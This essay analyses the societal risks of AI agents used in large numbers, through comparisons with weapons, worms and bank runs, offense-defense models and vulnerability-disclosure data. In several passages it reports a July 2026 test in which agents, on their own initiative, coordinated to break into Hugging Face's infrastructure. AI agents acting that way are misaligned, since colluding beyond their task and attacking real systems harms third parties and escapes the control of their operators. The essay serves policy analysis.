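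People can also panic quickly without agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Its customers had phones, online banking and many acquaintances in common. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion over roughly ten days before regulators seized it.

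Copies of one model could change how a bank run begins. People need different amounts of bad news before they move their savings, so a few usually withdraw early, which gives the bank some warning. If a million customers left the decision to instances of one model with the same instructions, the withdrawals might all come in the same minute, without that warning. Simulations by Anand and colleagues give a reason for doubt, since identical language models made different decisions when the case was unclear. But clear bad news, or a false report that every instance accepted, could still lead them all to withdraw.

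### New effects and faster ones

Earlier software already caused cascades at machine speed. Agents may bring the same effect to places that have no automatic halt, such as government websites or bank accounts.

People in different organisations have also shared errors. Before 2008, investors all over the world relied on a few credit rating agencies, whose models badly underestimated how many American mortgages could fail together. Agents' shared errors can span more subjects than a rating agency's. One model can be wrong about bonds, tenancy law and software in the same week, for customers who don't know that they depend on the same supplier.

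The Hugging Face incident seems stranger when compared with earlier software than when compared with a workforce. Earlier programs could spread from machine to machine and take instructions from a central server, but they did not argue with one another, divide up work that nobody had planned or persuade a doubtful member to join. Employees have always been able to conspire against their employer's rules, which is why employers supervise them, but software buyers are not used to guarding against this. The ability to rehearse on exact copies of a population is more plausibly new by either comparison, though the case for it so far rests on what the tipping experiment implies, not on any known attack.

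In March 2026, Stein wrote in *How are AI agents used?* that the structural risks of agents, which arise from large-scale use, were "mostly theoretical" and had "not yet materialised". His examples included floods of automated requests to government websites and "agent bank runs". He studied 177,436 tools that let agents use other software, and found that the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, had risen from 27% to 65% in 16 months.

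Stein's judgment now needs qualifying. Public offices do report being flooded, but mostly by people who paste in a chatbot's text by hand. No bank run by agents has come to light. But in the July incident, agents' dealings with one another led to an attack on a real company, and nobody could have reported such a case in March. The attack happened during a test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its customers' version could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure in that test more than a hundredfold.

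## Comparisons with weapons and other technologies that spread

Many people who forecast the effects of AI agents compare them to a technology that has already spread or that governments have contained. If agents are like nuclear weapons, a few states might keep control of them. If they are like dynamite, almost anyone will have them, but each user will do limited damage. If they are like computer worms, one student could cause trouble in a hundred countries.

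Such a forecast is only as reliable as the analogy it is based on. The table compares the technologies on cost, the people each unit needs, scarce materials, ease of copying, the organisation needed to use them well, and the harm one user can do. The entries are rough. For AI agents, a unit is one task of up to a day.

| | Cost per unit | People per unit | Scarce materials | Copying | Organisation needed | Harm one user can do |
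|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Millions of dollars, after billions for the programme | Thousands to build and guard it | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Very hard | A state | Destroys a city |
| Dynamite or assault rifle | A few dollars to a few hundred | One | None | Needs a factory | Little | Dozens of deaths |
| Piloted drone | $300–400 | At least one while it flies | Imported components | Needs a factory | Supply, repair and constant updates | A vehicle or a few people per flight |
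| Small autonomous weapon | $20–50 forecast, thousands in practice | Almost none, in theory | Specialised chips | Needs a factory | Unknown at large scale | Possibly mass killing |
| Computer worm | Almost nothing | None | None | Copies itself | One skilled author | Billions of dollars |
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | None | None | Instant | Little | Hides other crimes |
| AI agent | Cents to hundreds of dollars | None, or someone to check the work | Advanced chips, for large numbers | Instant for anyone who has the model | Little for simple tasks, much for work others rely on | Fraud against thousands of people, with no known upper limit |

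### Uranium and chips

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, rival states can match the best models within months, and training is getting cheaper. A government that wanted to keep capable models from the public would have to license developers, ban free downloads and perhaps restrict paid access. Even then, they say, one leak or one cheaper way to train a model could undo the effort.

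The usual reply is that advanced chips are a partial equivalent of uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes this comparison and notes that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The supply chain is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

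Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, discuss this reply in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They agree that chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium but think controls on them work imperfectly. Smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of weaker hardware. They argue that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and that it has to decide how to use that time.

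Chips matter more to the dispute over large numbers of agents than this exchange suggests. A group can't build a bomb without enriched uranium, but it can run a few agents without a data centre, on a good desktop computer. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is that 480,000 H100 chips did the work of 7 million people. At that rate a thousand digital workers need about 70 chips and a million need about 70,000, though the estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. A criminal could hide 70 chips in a rented warehouse, but 70,000 would be hard to hide because they would use as much electricity as a small city.

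Chip controls can therefore limit the size of a fleet of agents much better than the number of people who have one. They would do least about a hundred thousand small operators and could do more about a few enormous ones, but the enormous ones are mainly states and large companies that already own the chips.

Scarce material also explains less of the limited spread of nuclear weapons than the comparison implies. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have the bomb mostly because the others considered the drawbacks and decided against it. A determined government could have built one, with time and luck. Fewer than two hundred governments faced that choice, under pressure from allies and treaties. Nobody can apply the same pressure to a hundred thousand operators, most of whom want agents for ordinary office work and have no reason to hold back.

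Nuclear weapons are a poor model for the effects of large numbers because a single bomb is already different in kind from any earlier explosive. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees as it improves. An AI agent does about what one clerk does, so any difference in kind has to come from something other than what each agent can do.

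### Dynamite and rifles

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it to mines and railway builders. Within about fifteen years, revolutionaries in Russia and Irish nationalists in Britain were using it in bombs. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin tells this history and that of the Kalashnikov rifle in *Power to the People* (2020). She argues that the weapons that reach individuals tend to be cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and good enough for the job, but are rarely the most advanced. People often combine them with other inventions of the time.

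Agents fit Cronin's list well. They are cheap, they follow instructions in ordinary language, and companies sell them openly for harmless purposes. Their operators don't have to carry anything or travel.

The comparison also fails on that last advantage. A bomber in the 1880s had to take each bomb to its target and risk arrest or death every time, and a rifle needs someone to aim it. The harm therefore depended on how many people were willing to take part, and few were, even where anyone could buy dynamite. One of the worst attacks, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 38 people. A person who wanted to kill a thousand needed helpers, who might refuse or tell others about the plan.

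The state's response also changed daily life. In 1883 Britain rushed through a law making it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that dynamite attacks helped to expand the FBI's surveillance. A new law doesn't prove a new kind of effect under McKenna and Hartzog's rule, but it does show that a weapon that kills few people can still lead the state to watch everyone more closely.

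### Drones in Ukraine

Armies long had to choose between a few accurate, expensive weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. Michael Horowitz, who has worked on new weapons at the US defence department, thinks they no longer have to. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says war has entered an era of "precise mass", in which AI and cheap civilian parts make accurate weapons affordable in large numbers.

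Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers while watching its camera feed through a headset. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the price at $300 to $400. Ukrainian firms made no more than about 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, which at that price comes to roughly $1 billion. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) says that factories now have the capacity to make more than 8 million a year, though that is not actual output. It also credits FPV drones with 60% of Russian losses, a claim by one side in the war. But drone deliveries to the defence ministry have grown too, reaching almost 3.7 times the previous year's level by October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in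 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

The number of people needed to operate a drone has fallen much more slowly than its price. Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, that most cheap drones still need an operator each, and often several people. He calls human attention the bottleneck. Training an operator takes three to four weeks, and a drone's software, sensors and radios need updating every six to twelve weeks because the enemy learns to jam them.

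Software is beginning to reduce the number of people needed per drone. According to Defense One (2025), software from the company Swarmer cut the crew for a drone mission from nine people to three. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* reports that a typical deployment used only three drones, so there was still one person for each drone, although the software had worked with 25 in tests. *One pilot, five bombers* (Euromaidan Press) describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. The drones fly themselves for most of the trip, which can take more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

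Most FPV drones fly only once, like ammunition, so one pilot can use many of them in turn. A pilot who launched three a day would use about 1,100 a year, so 3 million drones would need about 2,700 pilots. But each drone needs its own pilot while it flies, so the number of pilots limits how many can attack at once, and drones are hardest to stop when many attack together.

Pilots also depend on drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and jamming, as Robert Tollast notes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones. According to Just Security, they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, though American officials thought the number was about half that. The drones cost only about $117,000 in all, but by Ukraine's account the operation took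 more than a year and a half to prepare, and every drone had its own operator.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) goes further, arguing that the belief that machines will replace large numbers of soldiers reflects Western wishes more than the needs of war. The war in Ukraine partly supports this argument. Drones have not eliminated the need for people, but a few thousand pilots now do damage that once took far more artillery shells than Ukraine had.

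AI agents have followed the same pattern so far. The machine's work quickly became cheap, but paying people to direct or check it is still expensive. Agents differ from drones in how their supply grows. Every additional drone has to be built in a factory, and almost 89% of Ukrainian producers depend on Chinese components, which have become harder to get since 2023. An operator can start more agents in minutes if there are spare chips to rent.

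### A million weapons and a few people

A weapon that needs no pilot would remove the limit that still applies in Ukraine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned about this for more than a decade. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without further human decisions. Russell (2016) argues in *Robots in war* that such weapons are dangerous mainly because they are scalable, meaning that their owner can do more harm simply by having more of them. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if there are a million soldiers to carry them and something like a nation-state to feed, train and supply those soldiers, whereas a few people would be enough to buy and program a million autonomous weapons.

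He gives a fuller version in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and because none needs supervision, all could attack at once. He concludes that large numbers of small weapons would become a weapon of mass destruction. They could also target specific groups, such as all the men of a certain age in a city, and would leave the buildings standing. A war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, such as the use of a nuclear bomb.

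Russell doesn't think mistakes would stop armies from using autonomous weapons. A self-driving car must hardly ever fail, but he says armies would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time because they could send three instead of one. Fraudsters can also tolerate failures because they can make more attempts.

The price has not fallen as Russell expected. Synced (2017) quotes him as saying that tiny mass-produced drones cost $20 to $50 each, so a million would cost $20 million to $50 million. In 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by Euromaidan Press estimated $2,000 to $3,000 for a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-time model. A million of the swarm drones would cost $2 billion to $3 billion. The comparison is loose because the Ukrainian drone is a different weapon from the one Russell imagines, and probably larger.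 But a terrorist group can't spend billions, and states with that much to spend already have other ways to kill people.

Size was a related obstacle. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that a fully autonomous quadcopter then had to be about half a metre wide to carry its computer and battery. It expected specialised chips to reduce the width to a few centimetres.

Russell's "few people" also leaves out the work of arming, storing, transporting and releasing a million small aircraft, and a container of explosives gives customs officers and informers a chance to intervene. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, has warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes more people, according to Euromaidan Press. Tollast writes that neither side has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, despite years of war and good reason to try. He also gives a reason for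 caution about such evidence. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, and the number is now about a hundred.

In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell expects people to develop countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of defending drones, but doubts that anyone would want to find out whether they work against millions of killerbots.

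His reasoning holds if each weapon really needs no person to operate it, because a shortage of willing people then no longer limits how many weapons an owner can use. That premise is still mostly a forecast for flying weapons. It is closer to true for AI agents, because nobody has to build, load or transport them. But agents carry no explosive. A million of them can take mostly money, time and privacy from people, and an agent needs a machine or a person to act for it before it can physically hurt someone.

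Russell describes a group of supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons who considered a compromise that would outlaw only those below a certain weight and explosive charge. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams and still roughly holds. An inspector can weigh a drone but not an AI agent. The nearest substitute would be a limit on how much computing one customer may rent, which a customer could evade by using several names.

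### Worms and encryption

Software is the only technology in the table that people can copy as easily as an AI model. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later a worm called WannaCry used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Unlike a stolen warhead, which would have armed only one group, the tools could be used by anyone who downloaded them, and the agency could not take them back.

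WannaCry is also a good precedent for the effects of sameness among copies of a program. Before running, each copy of the worm tried to contact a certain web address. A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed this and stopped most of the worm's spread by registering the address. One person could do this because every copy had the same weakness. More often, sameness has helped the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and they warn that many products built on one AI model would share its flaws in the same way.

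A worm also differs from an agent in its cost and reach. It runs on its victims' computers, so its author pays nothing for the millionth copy, while somebody has to pay for the computing time an agent uses on each task. A worm also follows a fixed script, so it can't tailor a message to each victim or try something else when the first attempt fails. A model that ran on stolen computers could adapt in these ways and would add no computing costs for its author, but the strongest models are still too large for the ordinary machines that worms usually infect.

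The American government's restrictions on exporting encryption are the standard example of a failed attempt to stop software from spreading. In the 1990s the government investigated a programmer, Phil Zimmermann, for releasing an encryption program that soon turned up abroad. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court decisions and policy changes eventually removed most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

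Kapoor and Narayanan tell this story in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as a warning against restricting AI. It is strong evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce, but much weaker evidence that lifting them is safe, because encryption only hides what people do, whereas an agent does things. Their other example may be a better guide for lawmakers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

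The precedent applies fully to open models, which anyone can download, but to a company's private model only if somebody steals it. Until then, the company can cut off a customer or change what the model will do. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open models are at most a few months behind. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which proposes using the delay before a dangerous ability becomes common as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn say much the same about export controls. These writers all doubt that a delay of months justifies the permanent powers that a serious attempt to stop the spread of AI would require, though none of them denies that governments can slow it.

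If they are right about the months, non-proliferation can't keep an ability out of private hands for good. Limiting how much of that ability one private group can use at once is still feasible, because downloading a model doesn't provide the data centre needed to run a million copies.

### Money, habits and organisation

Cheap weapons don't always spread quickly. According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the speed depends on how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. The price is lower if civilian industry makes the same technology. Organisations change more easily if they define their purpose broadly, spend on experiments and are young enough not to have fixed habits. Innovations that require a lot of both money and change, such as aircraft carriers, stay with a few rich navies that can reorganise around them.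 Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation.

Suicide bombing is Horowitz's most surprising case. It costs very little, yet some well-established groups, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not take it up, while many newer ones did. Horowitz argues that the older groups had built their methods, training and careers around keeping their members alive. The case shows that a low price isn't always enough for a method to spread, but it doesn't prove his theory, because suicide bombing might also have disgusted the older groups' supporters.

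The war in Ukraine gives the theory some more support. The United States copied Iran's Shahed attack drone within months of recovering examples from the battlefield. Just Security argues that nobody has copied the system that keeps Ukraine's drones useful, in which engineers at hundreds of competing firms hear from combat units and return modified drones within weeks. Some brigades rebuild up to half of the drones they receive.

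Agents need little money for simple tasks, so under the theory their spread depends mostly on organisation. Unlike earlier technologies, agents might supply that organisation themselves. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents organised themselves without instructions. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, mention "AI organizations", large groups of agents that a developer would run alongside existing institutions instead of fitting agents into them. They advise against building such groups because of the power the groups might acquire.

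But Horowitz means more than coordination. An organisation also has to find out whether its methods work and give up the ones that don't. The agents in July coordinated well enough to break into a company but spent days acting on a false belief about how the test was scored. Ukraine's engineers learn from soldiers at the front when a radio has stopped working. No number of agents could get that information without soldiers or sensors there.

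Agents can probably supply much of the missing organisation where the results of the work arrive digitally. A fraudster learns within days which message brought in money, and an agent can compare the results and rewrite the rest. The fraudster also has no existing staff to retrain or careers to protect. Under this theory, agents should therefore spread fastest among new and small groups doing purely digital work, and slowly among hospitals, ministries and armies.

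### How many people could do it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the number of people who could cause a disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none has been black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if invention continues, the world will eventually develop abilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it changes how it governs itself. He says that states currently can't reliably prevent individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction even if they suffered greatly themselves.

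He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass. Nobody would have needed uranium, and banning glass, metal and electricity would have been hopeless. In this case the number of people does the damage. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if he could. The chance that at least one does so follows the same arithmetic as Grimes's leaked secrets:

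chance of a disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is one in a million and N is the number of people who have the means. The chance is about 1% with 10,000 people, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million. It rises even if nobody in the group becomes more wicked or more skilled.

Toner describes a similar argument made by people who work on AI safety, that the world contains enough terrorists for somebody to misuse any sufficiently capable model. The argument is valid, but it assumes a technology that lets one person do enormous harm, and cheap agents are not obviously one. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack still requires materials, special equipment and practical skill that written advice doesn't provide. Applied to a fraud that costs each victim $1,000, the same reasoning predicts many frauds but no devastation.

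Only those who make their own decisions count towards N. A million agents that obey one operator add nothing to it, though they increase what that operator can do, which is a different danger. A hundred thousand operators with ten agents each do add to N, as buyers of dynamite did. If agents began to act on goals of their own, as Grace fears, they would count too, but copies of one model that all decide alike would add hardly more than one.

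Bostrom thinks that protecting such a world might take near-total surveillance, which he presents as something we might have to accept rather than as a plan. Surveillance on that scale used to need an enormous number of people. AI agents could do the watching instead, so the technology that may increase the number of dangerous people also makes it cheaper to monitor everyone.

### Which comparison fits

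Drones are the best guide to the effects of a fall in price, because they show what happens when something that only rich armies could afford comes to cost a few hundred dollars. They also show how long people are still needed afterwards. Russell's autonomous weapons are the closest comparison for obedience, since a few people could use a million of them without persuading anyone to help. Computer worms resemble AI agents in that they can be copied and the copies are alike, with the chance that one flaw stops them all. Nuclear weapons are comparable only in their dependence on a scarce input, and only to very large fleets of agents.

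Comparisons with weapons don't help explain the loss of friction in courts, job applications and public consultations. Arms-control inspectors look for people who intend harm, but most of the people who flood an office with well-written claims intend no harm, and many of the claims are valid. Chicago's sidewalk robots are a better comparison, because each robot's errand was reasonable and the problems came from the number of robots.

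Every comparison in the table also assumes a fairly fixed tool. A rifle made in 1960 still does what it did then, and its maker can't alter it remotely. A company that rents out agents can change overnight what a million of them can or will do, even if customers rented them for something else. No arms manufacturer has had this kind of control over its customers' tools, and anyone who breaks into the company gains it too.

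## Whether defence can be scaled up as cheaply

Defenders can run large numbers of agents too. If every fall in price helped them as much as it helps attackers, cheap agents might leave the public about as safe as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked more generally who gains when both sides invest more, and found that the answer can depend on how much they invest.

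### Ten flaws and two searchers

Their model of software concerns flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. N is the number of flaws in a program, A is the number that the attacker's effort would find, and D is the same for the defender:

flaws the attacker can use = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, and the rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender misses. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard.

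| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search for flaws, extra searching by both helps the attacker until each has found five, because they mostly find different flaws. After that it helps the defender, who has fewer flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. The enemy can concentrate where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line, but those gaps disappear once the army is big enough to hold the whole border.

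The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If both use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. New code favours the attacker, because the defender then has to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Defenders don't catch up in every kind of conflict. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90% chance of stopping it. On average, one missile in ten gets through, so an attack of a thousand missiles lands a hundred, compared with one from an attack of ten, even though the ship has fired a hundred times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for later work, but a spam filter seems closer to missile defence than to a search for flaws. Nobody can permanently fix the public's gullibility, so if scammers send more messages and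 the filter misses the same share, more of them arrive.

Even for software, the model leaves out the work of repair, because it counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If the defender repairs only a share q of the flaws it finds, and each side finds x of the ten, the attacker can use x × (1 − qx/10) flaws. When q is one half or less, this number keeps rising until both sides have found all ten, so the stage that favours the defender never comes. With q at 12%, the attacker ends up with 8.8 usable flaws out of ten.

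*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes repair in a model that runs over time. In its starting case, attackers' activity grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and repair them at 0.20, and the expected number of successful exploits levels off at 34. Doubling both sides' abilities raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and repair to 1.20. Repair is now faster than the attackers' growth, but discovery is slower, and the slower of the defenders' two tasks determines the outcome, so the expected number of exploits grows without limit.

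### Bug-finders before language models

Software developers have already been through one large improvement in the search for flaws. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and record which ones make it crash, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would reach a given piece of code. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have for years found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match, and that anyone could download them. They still became core tools of defence, because developers could run them too, knew their own systems better than outsiders did, and belonged to an industry that paid for much of the work.

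This is good evidence that a machine can be far better than people at finding flaws without giving attackers a lasting advantage. It is less reassuring about models that can also write the attack, because a fuzzer's user has to do that part. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition and say AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again for a while.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

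In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations.

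Searching for flaws was cheap. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), a thousand runs of the model on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. That is less than $1,000 per finding, not counting the cost of checking them. In an independent evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by OODA Loop, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when told to, doing work that would take professionals days.

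Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The table compares its figures for May with those it published in November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) preserves some of the May figures.

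| Open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and repaired about three. The backlog tripled even though the share repaired doubled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but this early average presumably covers only the flaws already repaired. It also warns that it misses some repairs, because projects don't always announce them.

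Not every report describes a real flaw, either. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. The data-transfer project curl, which stopped paying for bug reports in January, joined an Anthropic scanning service in the autumn. Its maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

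VulnCheck, a security company, is scathing about the project. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the headline count is 629. It compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is unfair to the people doing the repairs because most of these were never reported to them. But even 629 is a small share of the flaws that were reported. VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. That may mean that the flaws are not much use to attackers, or that it worked to keep them private until a repair was ready.

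Organisations that pay people to fix their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Customers of a related Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already on sale to the public.

curl also gives a hint of how far defenders still are from finding everything. Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found a single one, which could have meant that few were left. Five months later, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an early release to repair 22 more. If one of the most closely examined programs in the world still had that many, most others are probably nowhere near the point where further searching favours the defender.

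### Organisations that update late

A software patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows two months before the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect British hospitals, but many of their computers hadn't been updated.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out such organisations because it assumes defenders invest more as the threat grows. They cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and that 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. This neglect made some sense while, as Herley explained, most small targets were not worth an attacker's effort. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make these targets worth attacking, and think many firms will start spending on security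 only after an attack has hurt them.

When large companies search for more flaws in their software, a school can be worse off for a time. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a repair changed, and then attack anyone who still runs the old one. Models make this comparison faster. A school that takes three months to update therefore faces more known flaws when its suppliers repair more of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that current ways of installing repairs "were not built for this environment", according to IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026).

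Some small organisations avoid the problem by renting software that the supplier updates. Murphy and Stone reply that many also run old or home-made systems. But the British survey figures for 2025/2026 don't yet show the surge in attacks that they predicted.

Some defences don't depend on repairs. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that a small gain in how quickly defenders detect intruders, relative to how quickly intruders get past each defence, can make up for an enormous increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can get some of this gain by slowing intruders down. A hospital, for example, can require a person to approve large payments, limit how much data can leave at once and lock an account after a few wrong passwords. These measures cost little, but they also delay honest staff.

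### Making senders pay

Fraudulent messages and floods of well-written claims don't rely on flaws that anyone can fix. People have proposed defences against them that restore what human labour used to provide, either a cost for each attempt or some assurance about who is making it.

Computational postage is the oldest of these ideas. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that a sender's computer should have to solve a small puzzle for each email. An ordinary user would hardly notice a ten-second puzzle, but it would limit one machine to 8,640 emails a day. The recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly.

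Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers can solve puzzles on other people's hijacked computers. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop a significant number of legitimate senders, such as people who run mailing lists. The puzzles burden people with old computers most.

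Postage works even less well against agents. If a processor costs five cents an hour to rent, a ten-second puzzle costs about a seventieth of a cent to solve. That might matter to a spammer whose emails cost almost nothing, but not to a fraudster who already pays 50 cents for an agent's work on each target. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, has revived the idea by setting a puzzle for visitors to a website, and many open-source projects use it against programs that copy their pages in bulk. It can stop careless copying, but a company with a data centre can easily afford to solve the puzzles.

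Charging real money screens better, particularly if the charge is a refundable deposit. In the invented hiring example, a letter was worth $60 to any candidate, and a writing tool had cut its cost to $2 for a strong candidate and $8 for a weak one. A plain fee would have to be between $52 and $58 to keep out only the weak candidate, and it would take nearly all of the strong candidate's gain. Suppose instead that each candidate pays a $70 deposit, which the employer returns after reading a serious application. If strong candidates get it back nine times in ten and weak ones once in ten, the deposit costs a strong candidate $7 on average and a weak one $63. The strong candidate still gains $51 by applying, while the weak one loses $11.

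But a deposit doesn't save the employer any reading at first, and an employer who keeps the money has a reason to reject people. The deposit also shuts out candidates who don't have $70 to spare. Waivers like those for court fees would help, but somebody would have to check who qualifies. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began a trial that lets sites charge AI companies for each page their programs read. A program can avoid the charge by posing as an ordinary visitor.

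### Proving that someone is a person

*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) shows why it is hard to stop one participant in a network from posing as many. Members who know one another only through messages can test a newcomer by setting a task that uses up a resource such as computing time. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with a thousand times that member's resources can pass as a thousand members. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also reuse the same machine for one identity after another. Members could vouch for newcomers instead, but a large enough group of false members can vouch for one another.

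Douceur concluded that, outside unrealistic conditions, only a trusted authority that certifies identities can prevent one party from posing as many. Online communities managed without such an authority partly because keeping up a believable persona took a person's time. Agents can keep one up without taking that time, so it is hard to expose a fabricated crowd by talking to its members.

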